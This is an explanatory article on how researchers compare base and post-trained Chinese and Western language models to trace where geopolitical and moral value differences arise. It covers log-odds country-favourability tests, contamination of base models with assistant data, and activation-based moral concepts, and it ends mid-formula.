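# Base and post-trained Chinese language models: where value differences come from

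## Base and post-trained models, and what comparing them can show

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, given everything before it. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining they adjust the network's weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training they adjust the weights again, on much less data, until the model answers questions and follows instructions. Many developers publish the weights from both phases. Anyone can then download a matched pair of models of the same size from the same developer, made up of a base model, which only continues text, and a post-trained model, usually labelled "chat" or "instruct".

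Chinese and Western chat models differ on some political and moral questions and largely agree on others, but comparing chat models alone cannot show why. If a Qwen chat model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, sides with China in a border dispute, that position may come from the pretraining text or from post-training. Comparing each chat model with its base model, for both Chinese and Western models, can distinguish these causes, but only if the base model has not itself been post-trained and the same question works on both versions.

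### How developers train the two versions

Pretraining only trains a model to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next, and nobody marks its answers as right or wrong. The Qwen Team pretrained the models in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Any patterns in that text about countries, families or religions can carry over into the models' predictions. A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide for users of the series, warns that base models may need examples in the prompt, or more training, before they follow instructions.

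Post-training uses two main kinds of data, demonstrations and preference examples. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a demonstration (x, y) as an instruction and a satisfactory response, and a preference example (x, y⁺, y⁻) as an instruction, a better response and a worse one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on demonstrations with the same next-token objective as pretraining. For Qwen2, annotators ranked responses from Qwen models, and the rankings supplied both kinds of data. To minimise human labelling, the team also had models write solutions to maths problems and kept those that reached the right answer, ran generated code against tests, and had models write other responses under a predefined set of principles. A developer's values can enter through the ranking criteria, through the principles, or unnoticed through the tendencies of the model that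 writes the examples.

Preference optimisation then trains on the triples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Alibaba used for Qwen2, changes the weights so that y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻. An older route goes through a reward model, a separate model that learns from preference data to give any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the usual objective as

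average of R(q, o) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where q is a question, o the model's output, R the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a reference copy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The price exists because the reward model learned from the reference copy's answers and may score unfamiliar ones badly. In maths and coding, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and can then drop the KL term. No such program exists for the question of who was right in a trade dispute, so there the scores depend on whoever, or whatever, judged the examples.

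Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Qwen's template can include a system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. In Qwen's documented version, the default message identifies the model as Qwen, "created by Alibaba Cloud".

### What counts as a value

"Values" here covers several things that researchers measure in different ways: the stance a model takes on a contested statement, the option it picks in an opinion survey, the country it favours in a dispute, and the concepts it associates with moral words such as "fairness" or "loyalty", in its output or its internal activity. A value in this sense is a regularity, and doesn't require the model to believe anything. A model can show one kind without another, so its survey answers are weak evidence of which country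 it favours in a border dispute, and vice versa.

Asking models to choose between countries gives the cleanest numbers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, describe incidents between named countries, such as a military aircraft crossing a border and being shot down, and ask the model which side acted more justifiably. They then compute the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answer letters. If the letter for China gets 73% and the other gets 27%, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1 and the log-odds are +1. At +3 the odds are about 20 to 1, and at 0 they are even. The model's China-favourability is its average log-odds over many such disputes.

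### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose a Chinese and a Western developer each release a matched pair, and the same test yields a score for all four models. Call the change from base to post-trained model the shift. Then, by simple arithmetic,

released gap = base gap + (Chinese shift in post-training − Western shift in post-training)

where each gap is the Chinese score minus the Western one.

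In an invented example, the Chinese base model scores +1.5 on China-favourability and the Western base model scores −0.5, a gap of 2.0. Post-training raises the Chinese model's score by 0.2 and the Western model's by 0.1, so the released models score +1.7 and −0.4. The gap is now 2.1, of which 2.0 was already present in the base models.

In the second case, the Chinese base model starts at −0.1 and the Western one at −0.2, a gap of 0.1. Post-training moves the Chinese model up by 1.6, to +1.5, and the Western model down by 0.4, to −0.6. The gap between the released models is again 2.1, but post-training accounts for 2.0 of it, and a fifth of that comes from the Western developer. Someone who tested only the chat models would see the same gap in both cases and would probably attribute all of it to the Chinese model.

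Similarity needs the same treatment and is a little easier to misinterpret. The invented scores below could come from a values survey where a higher score means answers closer to the average American's.

| Invented case | Chinese base → post-trained | Western base → post-trained | Base gap | Released gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike as bases | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Made alike by tuning | −0.6 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
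| Alike throughout, but moved together | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the top row, the pretrained models are already alike and already lean American. In the middle row, post-training moved the Chinese model toward the American one. In the bottom row, nearly all of the American lean appeared during tuning, in both models at once. The formula doesn't capture this shift because the gap between the models hardly changes, which makes their likeness look inherited from pretraining. Researchers studying similarity therefore have to report the scores as well as the gaps. Even the scores don't show why two models moved together. Their developers may have bought similar tuning data, one model may have learned from the other's outputs (distillation), or the two teams may have independently wanted the same kind of assistant.

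The formula is true by definition. It assigns a difference to a phase of training but doesn't identify what in that phase caused it. The shift includes the effects of everything the developer did between the two releases, and Bladon and Bent point out that a preference between countries could be a side effect of tuning for helpfulness or for fewer refusals. A shift also depends on the base model being tuned, so experiments that apply the same data to different bases are useful. The difference between two shifts combines the errors of four measurements. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.2, the difference has one of 0.4, so a result of 0.5 would be weak evidence of a real difference. Testing all four models on the same items can reduce the error somewhat. Comparing one Chinese and one Western model also covers only two developers, so conclusions about countries require several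 developers from each side.

### Assistant data in base models

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training only if the base model had no assistant training. Few recent base models clearly meet that standard, and the Qwen models, which much of this research uses, are among the doubtful cases.

Yang and colleagues state that they included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in Qwen2's pretraining data, as they had for earlier Qwen models, to improve instruction following. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), a paper on training models to reason without labelled answers, reports, citing the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on web text mixed with question-answer pairs generated by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. If so, the output of one generation's post-trained models was used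 to train the next generation's base models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team used Qwen2.5 models, including specialised ones for maths and code, to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-answering, instructions and code for Qwen3's pretraining.

The effect is visible in how the models behave. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave six base models 500 maths questions, with and without a template, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 bases always tried to answer, even without a template. Llama and DeepSeek bases needed a template to do well, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one, so the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". They suspect that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on texts that joined questions with their answers, which left the bases already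 "SFT-like". *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a similar contrast. Qwen2.5 bases followed an instruction to put the final answer in a box, while Llama 3 bases gave answers too inconsistent for the training method to converge. Both papers offer the training-data explanation as a hypothesis, but the precedent of Qwen2 makes it a good one.

Western developers do this too. Arcee, an American company, had a contractor generate over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, partly by turning web pages into question-answer pairs, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *dQwen3.5* (2026), a project that trained on the Nemotron pretraining data published by the chip maker NVIDIA, lists among its sources a Nemotron pretraining subset with "SFT" in its name. The line between pretraining and post-training has blurred generally, so a Western base model isn't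 guaranteed to be a clean reference point for a Chinese one.

Outsiders cannot always find out how a base model was trained. On Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, a user who wanted a clean starting point for new training asked the Qwen team what had gone into Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The user had noticed that the model's description calls it "pre-trained only" but also gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The user asked for only a high-level answer about whether the training had included steps such as SFT, preference optimisation, safety training or continued pretraining on chat data. The thread shows no reply from the team. The second label may simply have been copied from the chat model's description, but researchers who rely on the checkpoint have to guess how it was trained.

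How much this harms the comparison depends on what the assistant data contains. Most of the synthetic text that developers describe concerns maths, code and general knowledge, and a model can answer algebra questions like an assistant while its answers about a border dispute still reflect news in its pretraining data. Where assistant data does carry a lean, the base score includes some of the effect of post-training, and the formula attributes that effect to pretraining. Examples of careful, even-handed answers could also weaken a lean that the raw text had produced, making the base model look more neutral than its corpus. Bladon and Bent suspect that the base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was trained on instruction-style data, so they exclude it from their claim about base models.

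### Bases that learn from other developers' models

The Chinese and Western bases should not have learned from each other's outputs either. If a Chinese base was trained on a lot of text written by an American chatbot, the base gap shrinks, and the remaining similarity seems to come from shared internet data when part of it comes from copying. This can happen unintentionally, since any recent web crawl includes chatbot text.

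Training text can pass on a model's opinions even when it doesn't express any. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by tuning copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B towards opposite sides of American opinion. They used these copies as teachers, having them answer sets of 5,000 questions on commonsense, general knowledge or school arithmetic, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on their teachers' leanings, although the data contained no opinion questions. One of them was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the preference had passed from an American model family to a Chinese one, though the transfer to Qwen was the weakest of the three measured. The training data was concentrated and came from teachers deliberately given strong leanings, so the effect could be far smaller if the same material were scattered through trillions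 of pretraining tokens. Even so, the result means that synthetic maths problems can't be assumed to have no effect on a model's values.

### Getting a usable answer from a base model

Even a perfectly clean base model is hard to test in practice, because it hasn't been trained to answer test questions.

The first problem in comparing base and post-trained models is the chat template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared how often Qwen3-1.7B used certain philosophical words before and after post-training. With chat-formatted prompts, the base model produced "token-level gibberish" because it could not interpret the special markers. They therefore had to give it plain prompts preceded by a short instruction, while the post-trained model received chat-formatted prompts. "Philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's responses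 to introspective questions and 34% of the post-trained model's. The researchers acknowledge that this difference mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

The prompt can have a very large effect on results. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given the bare question and 0.0% under a template designed for another model. Such a collapse is easy to spot in maths, where there is a right answer, but in a values test it may just look like moderation. A smaller concern is that Qwen's default system message names Alibaba as the model's creator, while a plain prompt to the base model does not. Some of a measured shift towards China could come from that sentence, which researchers can check by removing it.

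Multiple-choice questions have a different problem, position bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave three base models questions from American opinion polls and recorded which option number each model rated most probable. Qwen3-8B-Base chose the first option on 94.9% to 100% of the questions, depending on the question set. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, a model from the American institute Ai2, did so on 98.7% to 100%. The researchers concluded that these outputs "cannot be interpreted as value preferences" and left the base models out of their analysis.

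A careless analysis could easily have kept them in, because a model can look politically balanced even when its answers don't depend on the questions. Suppose Democrats and Republicans disagree on 100 questions, and the first option is the Democratic answer on 50 and the Republican answer on the other 50. A model that always picks the first option would agree with each party half the time and get a perfect score for balance.

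Bladon and Bent correct for position by asking every question twice, with the countries in both orders, and averaging the results. For example, if a base model leans towards China by 0.5 in log-odds and the first position adds a pull of 4, the reading is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 with China listed first and 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 with China listed second. The average is 0.5, which recovers the lean even though the position effect is eight times as large. If the researchers had recorded only the winning letter, they would have counted one choice for each country and missed the lean. So the finding about Qwen3-8B-Base rules out measuring values in base models by counting top choices, but it doesn't rule out measuring them in other ways. Averaging cancels the position effect exactly only if the effect is equally strong in both orders, which is an assumption.

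It also helps to check the answer mass, which is the total probability the model puts on the permitted letters. Six of the seven base models that Bladon and Bent tested put at least 99% there. The base model from the French company Mistral put 0.04% there, so its log-odds compare two tiny probabilities and leave out nearly everything the model predicts.

### Two meanings of a neutral base

A base model that scores close to zero may have no preference, or it may have one that the test fails to bring out. Bladon and Bent raise this problem about their own results, and it applies to almost every comparison of base and post-trained models.

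Suppose a model leans towards China by +2 both before and after post-training, so post-training changes nothing. If the test detects none of the lean in the base model and all of it in the chat model, the scores are 0 and +2, and the formula attributes the entire lean to post-training. If the test detects half of the lean in the base model, the formula still attributes +1 to post-training. A test that works poorly on base models therefore exaggerates the effect of post-training. Slanted assistant data in the base model's training data usually has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

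The clearest real case is Qwen2.5, where Bladon and Bent measured a China-favourability of −0.15 in the base model, not significantly different from zero, and +2.91 in the chat version. Both versions put about 99% of their probability on the permitted letters. The researchers take this as evidence against the simplest explanation, that pretraining on Chinese text produces pro-China answers, but they do not claim that the base has no hidden lean. Their caution seems right, because the results do not show that the base's choice of letter depends on what happened in the story. The chat score shows only that the test can detect a preference in the chat model, and the high probability on permitted letters shows only that the base responds to the format.

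A control question would help if the pretraining text leaned so heavily one way on it that any working test should detect the lean. If a base favours the victim over the aggressor in a one-sided invasion but stays at zero on China, the zero becomes much more believable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suggest putting a few worked examples in the base's prompt to show it the format. They have not tried this, and for values the examples would need careful balancing. The most reliable way to get a base to answer in the right format is to fine-tune it briefly on that format, as Liu, Xu and colleagues do at the start of all their experiments. But when they used opinion data balanced between two groups, most of the resulting models were close to neutral between the groups, and it was impossible to tell whether the neutrality came from the base or the balanced data.

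## Seven model pairs judging disputes between countries

Bladon and Bent made the most direct comparison so far of base and post-trained models from China and the West. Their title states their conclusion that geopolitical bias comes from the people who tune the models, not from the pretraining data. Their evidence is strong for one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and much weaker for the other six.

The researchers tested seven pairs of models. Each pair comes from a different developer and consists of a base model and its post-trained version. The three Western pairs are Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, LLaMA 3 8B from Meta and Gemma 4 8B from Google. The four Chinese pairs are Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba, Baichuan 2 7B from Baichuan, Yi 1.5 9B from 01.AI and GLM 4 9B from Zhipu. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. They wanted models that would fit on a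 single consumer graphics card, with both versions free to download, and at least three developers each from China and the West.

### From a story to a score

The test consists of 79 short stories about incidents between two countries, with blanks for the countries' names. The stories cover 13 types of incident, including border skirmishes, cyber attacks, trade coercion, espionage and sovereignty disputes. The researchers filled the blanks with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries: China, the United States, Japan, France, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela. They ran the stories in English, French and Chinese.

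Some stories make one side look worse, whichever country it is. To balance this, each type of incident has versions in which the first country starts the trouble and versions in which the second does. Running each story with the countries in both orders cancels position bias and gives each country both roles.

In the story about the military aircraft, country B shoots down country A's plane, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was a mistake. Suppose a model has to choose which country acted more justifiably, and gives these invented probabilities:

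| Version of the story | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Log-odds for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese plane (A), American interceptors (B) | 0.60 | 0.39 | +0.43 |
| American plane (A), Chinese interceptors (B) | 0.10 | 0.89 | +2.19 |

The average, +1.31, is the model's China-favourability for this story and this pair of countries. The two rows differ because the model also favours side B by 0.88. It may favour the letter itself or whichever country is defending its airspace. Averaging the rows removes this effect in either case.

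The researchers then ask which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should now choose the other country, so its score for China should turn negative. If it scores +1.3 again, it is choosing China's name regardless of the question, and the first score is not evidence of which side it favours.

This second question also serves as a filter on the stories. Bladon and Bent kept a story only if the sign flipped between the two questions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of 14 models and three languages. The main results come from the 31 of 79 stories that passed. The exact cut-off matters little. At 50%, 75 stories pass and every effect keeps its direction. At 90%, only 18 pass, and Qwen's scores barely move, to −0.13 for the base model and +3.05 for the chat version.

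The 90% version also helps to check whether the base models' answers depend on the question at all, which the 70% filter barely tests. At 70%, a story needs 30 flips out of 42 to pass. If the chat models supply all 21 of theirs, the base models need only nine out of 21, which is no better than chance. At 90%, a story needs 38 flips, so at least 17 must come from base models. On those 18 stories, most base readings therefore depend on whether the question asks for the more or the less justified side, though Qwen's three readings could be among the exceptions.

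DeepSeek-LLM 7B, a Chinese model, failed a related check. If a model has real preferences, its scores on the two questions should be negatively correlated across stories. The correlation was −0.62 for Qwen's chat version, but +0.91 for DeepSeek's base version and +0.06 for its chat version, so Bladon and Bent dropped the DeepSeek pair. That seems right, because a model that names the same country either way has no usable score. A negative correlation in each of the other base models would have been good evidence that they were following the question, but among the models they kept, Bladon and Bent report the correlation only for Qwen's chat version. They also dropped InternLM 2.5 7B because of a software incompatibility, and some models with under a billion weights because they always chose the same letter.

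Two of the Chinese chat models needed a correction before their scores were meaningful. The test measures the probability of "A" and "B" as the next token, but GLM's chat version starts every answer with a line break, which left the letters with a probability of about three in 100 million. Yi's chat version often starts with an opening bracket or a word such as "Given". The researchers added the line break for GLM, or the bracket for Yi, to the end of the prompt and then measured the probabilities of the letters. This reversed the direction of Yi's result. Its base model scores −0.47, and its chat version went from −0.22 before the correction to −0.72 after it. Without the bracket, Yi would have appeared to move towards China, and all seven developers would have fitted the expected pattern. The corrected score is better because Yi then puts practically all its probability on the letters.

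### Scores by developer

The table gives China-favourability for English prompts. For LLaMA 3 and Gemma 4, Bladon and Bent report a range for the base-model scores and the shifts, and the table's approximate values are derived from that range and the average shift across the seven families.

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
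| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| LLaMA 3 | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

After post-training, Qwen moves from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. (The abstract describes this as an 18-fold shift, but the base model started slightly below even, so the shift is about 21-fold.) No other model is clearly pro-China after post-training. Baichuan's +0.17 is not significantly different from zero, GLM is just below zero, and Yi leans against China, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06). All three Western models move against China.

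Post-training also widened the spread of preferences across the eight countries in six of the seven model families. Excluding GLM, the spread ranged from 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base models and from 7.7 to 33.6 points in their chat versions. In Qwen, it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 points.

The largest gap between two released models is the one between Qwen and Mistral. Splitting it with the formula from the previous section gives

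5.68 = 0.58 (base gap) + 5.10 (difference between the shifts)

On these figures, post-training accounts for 90% of the gap between Qwen and Mistral, and two-fifths of that comes from Mistral's shift. But the Mistral figures are unreliable, because the base model puts almost no probability on the answer letters and even the chat version puts only 9% on them in English. Gemma is a safer comparison because both its versions answer with the letters. The gap between Qwen and Gemma is 3.92, of which about 0.1 comes from the base models and about 3.8 from post-training, which supports the same conclusion.

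The released Baichuan and Gemma models' scores differ by 1.18, though their base models score almost the same. Baichuan's post-training contributed 0.42 of the gap and Google's about 0.75. Anyone who treated Gemma, the American model, as the neutral reference would wrongly attribute the larger part of the gap to Baichuan.

The scores also vary with China's opponent. Qwen strongly favours China against Japan (+4.39), the United States (+4.34) and France (+4.24), but less so against Venezuela (+1.11) and Indonesia (+0.78). Bladon and Bent call this an anti-Western gradient. Yi favours China over the United States (+1.43) but Canada over China (−1.80). Baichuan favours China only against Indonesia and Venezuela.

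The Western models judge China most harshly in disputes with Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least harshly in disputes with the United States. This doesn't look much like favouritism towards the developer's country, and Mistral's chat version even scores −1.46 on favouring France in English. The researchers count a Western model as moving in its maker's direction if it simply moves away from China. A tendency to side with smaller countries against great powers would explain the pattern about as well, but the researchers don't test for it.

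Qwen leans the same way in every type of dispute, from +0.54 in disputes over technology exports to +4.95 in sovereignty disputes. The average is nearly identical for politically charged types (+3.10) and routine ones (+3.09). A rule for handling a short list of sensitive subjects would probably have produced a more uneven pattern.

### The language of the prompt

The evidence for the second half of the paper's title, on prompt language, is mixed. Five of the seven chat models favour China more in Chinese than in English. Mistral's score rises most (+2.64), followed by Yi (+0.88), LLaMA (+0.69), Gemma (+0.61) and GLM (+0.25). Baichuan's score falls by 0.47, and Qwen's falls from +2.91 to +1.92. Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen is already saturated in English, which could explain why its score doesn't rise in Chinese, but not why it falls by 0.99.

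The base models are more consistent than the chat models. All seven shift towards China when the prompt is in Chinese, by amounts from +0.06 to +0.81. Their average shift is +0.32, compared with +0.52 for the chat models, but the difference is not statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.66). The researchers correctly conclude that they have not shown that post-training strengthens the effect of Chinese prompts.

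The base results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. If each base model were equally likely to move either way, all seven would move in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. So during pretraining, models from every country may have picked up a slightly more pro-China outlook from Chinese text than from English text. But the seven results aren't fully independent, because they all use the same translations. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote those translations in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A base model that continues a story in Xinhua's style might lean towards China because of the style rather than the language.

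The clearest language effect in a single model is Mistral's in French. Its score for favouring France goes from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, an unusually large shift. Its answer mass also rises from 9% to 60%, so the two scores describe very different shares of what the model would have written. According to the paper's text, Mistral is the only chat model with a positive score for France in any language, but the accompanying table lists positive scores under French prompts for five others, with Gemma highest at +0.57.

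Bladon and Bent also tested prompts with the story in one language and the question in the other. Mistral scored −3.02 on China with everything in English, −0.03 with only the story in Chinese, and −1.09 with only the question in Chinese. They attribute nearly all of the effect to the story, but switching only the question to Chinese moved the score by 1.9. For Qwen, changing the story's language cut the score by about 0.6, and changing the question's language cut it by about 0.7.

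### Rewording, reasoning and requests for neutrality

Before each question to a chat model, the researchers added a sentence granting that both sides had valid perspectives, to reduce refusals. They left it out for the base models. This difference mattered little in Qwen and Mistral, the only two families they checked, where removing the sentence changed the chat scores by at most 0.3. With the same wording for both versions, Qwen's shift was between +3.20 and +3.35 and Mistral's was between −2.27 and −2.58. Asking "Who was in the right?" or using other phrasings changed the size of the scores by up to 30% but never their sign.

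They also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen ranked the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest, at +0.88, and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, at −1.03. Mistral ranked "Bretherland" first and put "Zhaodong" well below neutral. Neither model's training data can have described these countries' conduct, so some of the preference must come from the sound of the names rather than remembered facts about China. The researchers report this test only for chat models, so it is unclear whether the base models have the same associations.

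In a harder test, Bladon and Bent had each chat model write a one- or two-sentence explanation before picking a letter, 60 times per model. They recorded both the letter and the log-odds at the moment of choosing. Six of the seven models kept the sign of their original score. The exception was Baichuan, which is near zero on both measures.

The sizes changed a great deal, though. Qwen fell from +2.91 (odds of 18 to 1) to +0.84 (a little over 2 to 1). Its choices favoured China almost exactly half the time, because it tended to choose B whichever country that was. When China was B, Qwen argued that China's action was more justified, and in the mirror-image story it argued for Indonesia. GLM, a Chinese model, looked neutral on the quick question at −0.10 but turned strongly against China, to −2.47, after writing a sentence or two of reasoning. Gemma went from −1.01 to −4.65. When the researchers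 replaced the models' reasoning with a fixed neutral passage, GLM stayed close to neutral at −0.32, but Gemma still moved to −2.35.

Qwen's log-odds still favour China, but these results mean that its score of +2.91 overstates the lean a user would notice in a reasoned answer. This version of the test did not include the base models, so it can't show how much of GLM's stronger lean came from post-training.

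Finally, the researchers told Qwen's chat version to answer as neutrally as possible, regardless of the countries. Its score for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37 on the "more justifiably" question and went from −3.11 to −1.99 on the "less justifiably" question. This left 44% of the preference on the first question and 64% on the second. The researchers write that more than half of the preference survives, which is true of the second question and of the average, but not of the first. Even on the first question, the odds still favored China by about 4 to 1, a substantial lean that an operator could not remove with one line in the system message.

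### Does the bias originate in post-training?

The claim probably holds for Qwen, at least for the bias this test can detect. The base and chat versions both answer in the right format, and the gap between them is large and persists when the questions are reworded. The paper's title makes the claim about language models in general, for which the evidence is weaker.

Six of the seven developers' models moved in the expected direction, which was towards China for Chinese models and away from it for Western ones. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032, but that result depends on GLM and Mistral, the two most doubtful families. Recalculating from the reported shifts gives p of about 0.07 without GLM and about 0.17 without either.

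GLM's results are doubtful. Bladon and Bent suspect that its base was trained on instruction-style data, so they exclude it from their claim about bases. At −1.47, it has by far the strongest lean of the seven bases, and post-training nearly removed that lean. The spread of GLM's preferences across countries also shrank, from 19.9 percentage points to 3.8, while the other six families' spreads grew. At face value, GLM's bias came from pretraining and its developer tuned it away.

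Their suspicion has some support, because Zhipu did add instruction data on maths, reasoning and code while pretraining this model. But it is hard to see how algebra and programming exercises would bias a model against China. The rest of the training text, which was mostly Chinese and English according to Zhipu's technical report, *ChatGLM* (2024), offers no obvious explanation either. Qwen's base very likely contains assistant data too, yet it remains in the analysis. Excluding one base after seeing its unusual score, when others have similar data, makes it easier to conclude that bases are neutral.

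All seven near-neutral base models, including the four Chinese ones, score below zero on China. Most of the leans are small, and an oddity in the stories could explain them. But if they are real, the models all had a slight bias against China in English before post-training, whatever their country of origin.

Post-training may then have amplified that bias instead of creating one. Tuned models tend to give more decisive answers, and if tuning multiplied every preference by four, a base model at −0.25 would become a chat model at −1. The Western models fit this rather well, since each one's chat score is roughly four times its base score, although the Mistral figures are weak evidence. Qwen doesn't fit, because amplification can't turn a negative score of −0.15 into +2.91. Bladon and Bent's conclusion that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" the preferences is therefore more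 accurate than their title. Comparing each model's full ranking of the eight countries before and after tuning would help test this, because amplification should keep the order and widen the gaps.

### Newer models and missing topics

The tested models are small, and most are old by the standards of late 2026. For example, Zhipu released GLM-4-9B in June 2024, according to its page for the *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025). Larger and newer models may behave differently, and some evidence suggests that the Chinese ones do.

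*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 released models to agree or disagree with statements about US–China disputes and with the same statements reversed. On its scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), all five Chinese models leaned toward China, from −0.35 for GLM 5.1 to −1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The five American models ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. Four of the Chinese models' scores were clearly different from zero, so Qwen is no longer the exception it was among the older models.

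All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin, including a newer Qwen, which reverses the odd result for Qwen 2.5. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) found the same direction in most current models and much larger differences between languages in the Chinese ones. Neither study includes base models, so they add evidence about what released models do but not about why.

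Bladon and Bent also had to leave out the disputes where they expect Chinese models to differ most, such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Their method needs stories in which either country could play either part, and no such story exists for the Tiananmen crackdown. Guey and colleagues found an average difference between American and Chinese models of 1.50 points on Taiwan and only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. The seven-pair study may therefore understate how far apart the released models are, and it can't show whether their base models already differ on the omitted disputes.

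The format also has drawbacks. Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made models reason more often about what response the test expected. Longer answers are closer to normal use, but a person or another model has to grade them. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had seven newer models write legal analyses of invented conflicts with the countries' roles swapped, and used Claude to judge which country came off better. In a subset of these analyses, the United States came off better than China in 79% of the cases with a clear winner. The figure dropped to 54% when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude. Much of the apparent lean toward the United States may therefore come from Claude's grading, although hiding the names could also have removed context that Claude legitimately used. Log-odds avoid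 this problem because no second model has to interpret the answer.

The study can't show which part of post-training changed Qwen. Bladon and Bent suggest repeating the test on models whose developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, as Ai2 does for its OLMo series.

Researchers have tracked other kinds of bias through the stages of post-training, with differing results. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the measured proportion of bias in a 7B OLMo model doubled during supervised fine-tuning, from about 18% to 36%, then rose to 46% after DPO and 52% after a final round of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a 32B OLMo model's preference for harmless options did not change during supervised fine-tuning but rose sharply during DPO. A sister model went through the same stages without acquiring the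 preference. Its DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the first model's compared chat responses, so the preference probably came from the content of the data rather than the training method. Finding out whether something similar happened to Qwen would require Alibaba's intermediate checkpoints, and preferably its preference data too.

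## Moral concepts inside Qwen, Llama and Mistral before and after tuning

Base models are difficult to get answers from, but researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a model's internal activity while it processes a text. Pretraining prepares a model to process text, so the same procedure works on both the base and post-trained versions of a model.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines moral concepts in seven matched pairs of base and post-trained models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Qwen3-30B, Meta's Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), and Mistral-7B. It concludes that moral concepts form during pretraining and that post-training rearranges them. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese and Western base models share moral concepts, but much weaker evidence that they share values, because a model can distinguish loyalty from betrayal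 without favouring either.

### Finding a moral concept in the activations

The study uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed to describe what people care about when they judge right and wrong. It has five main foundations: care (concern about suffering), fairness (justice and cheating), loyalty (to one's group), authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions) and sanctity (purity and disgust). The theory predicts that care and fairness go together because both protect individuals, and that the other three do because they unite groups.

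A model's activations are the numbers that its layers compute for each token. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 of them. If these numbers consistently shift in a certain way when the text is about suffering, that shift is a direction, and researchers can measure how far the activations for any new text lie along it.

To find the direction for care, Yu and colleagues used 242 one-sentence stories about harm or ridicule, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They compared these with 216 stories in which someone merely breaks a social convention. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, wrote most of the stories, and human experts reviewed them. At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of every story and computed

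v = average for care stories − average for convention stories, scaled to length 1

They then tested the direction on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. A post with activations h gets the score s = v · h, which is higher the further its activations point towards care. The last step compares the scores of care posts with those of non-moral posts:

separability = W₁ / σ

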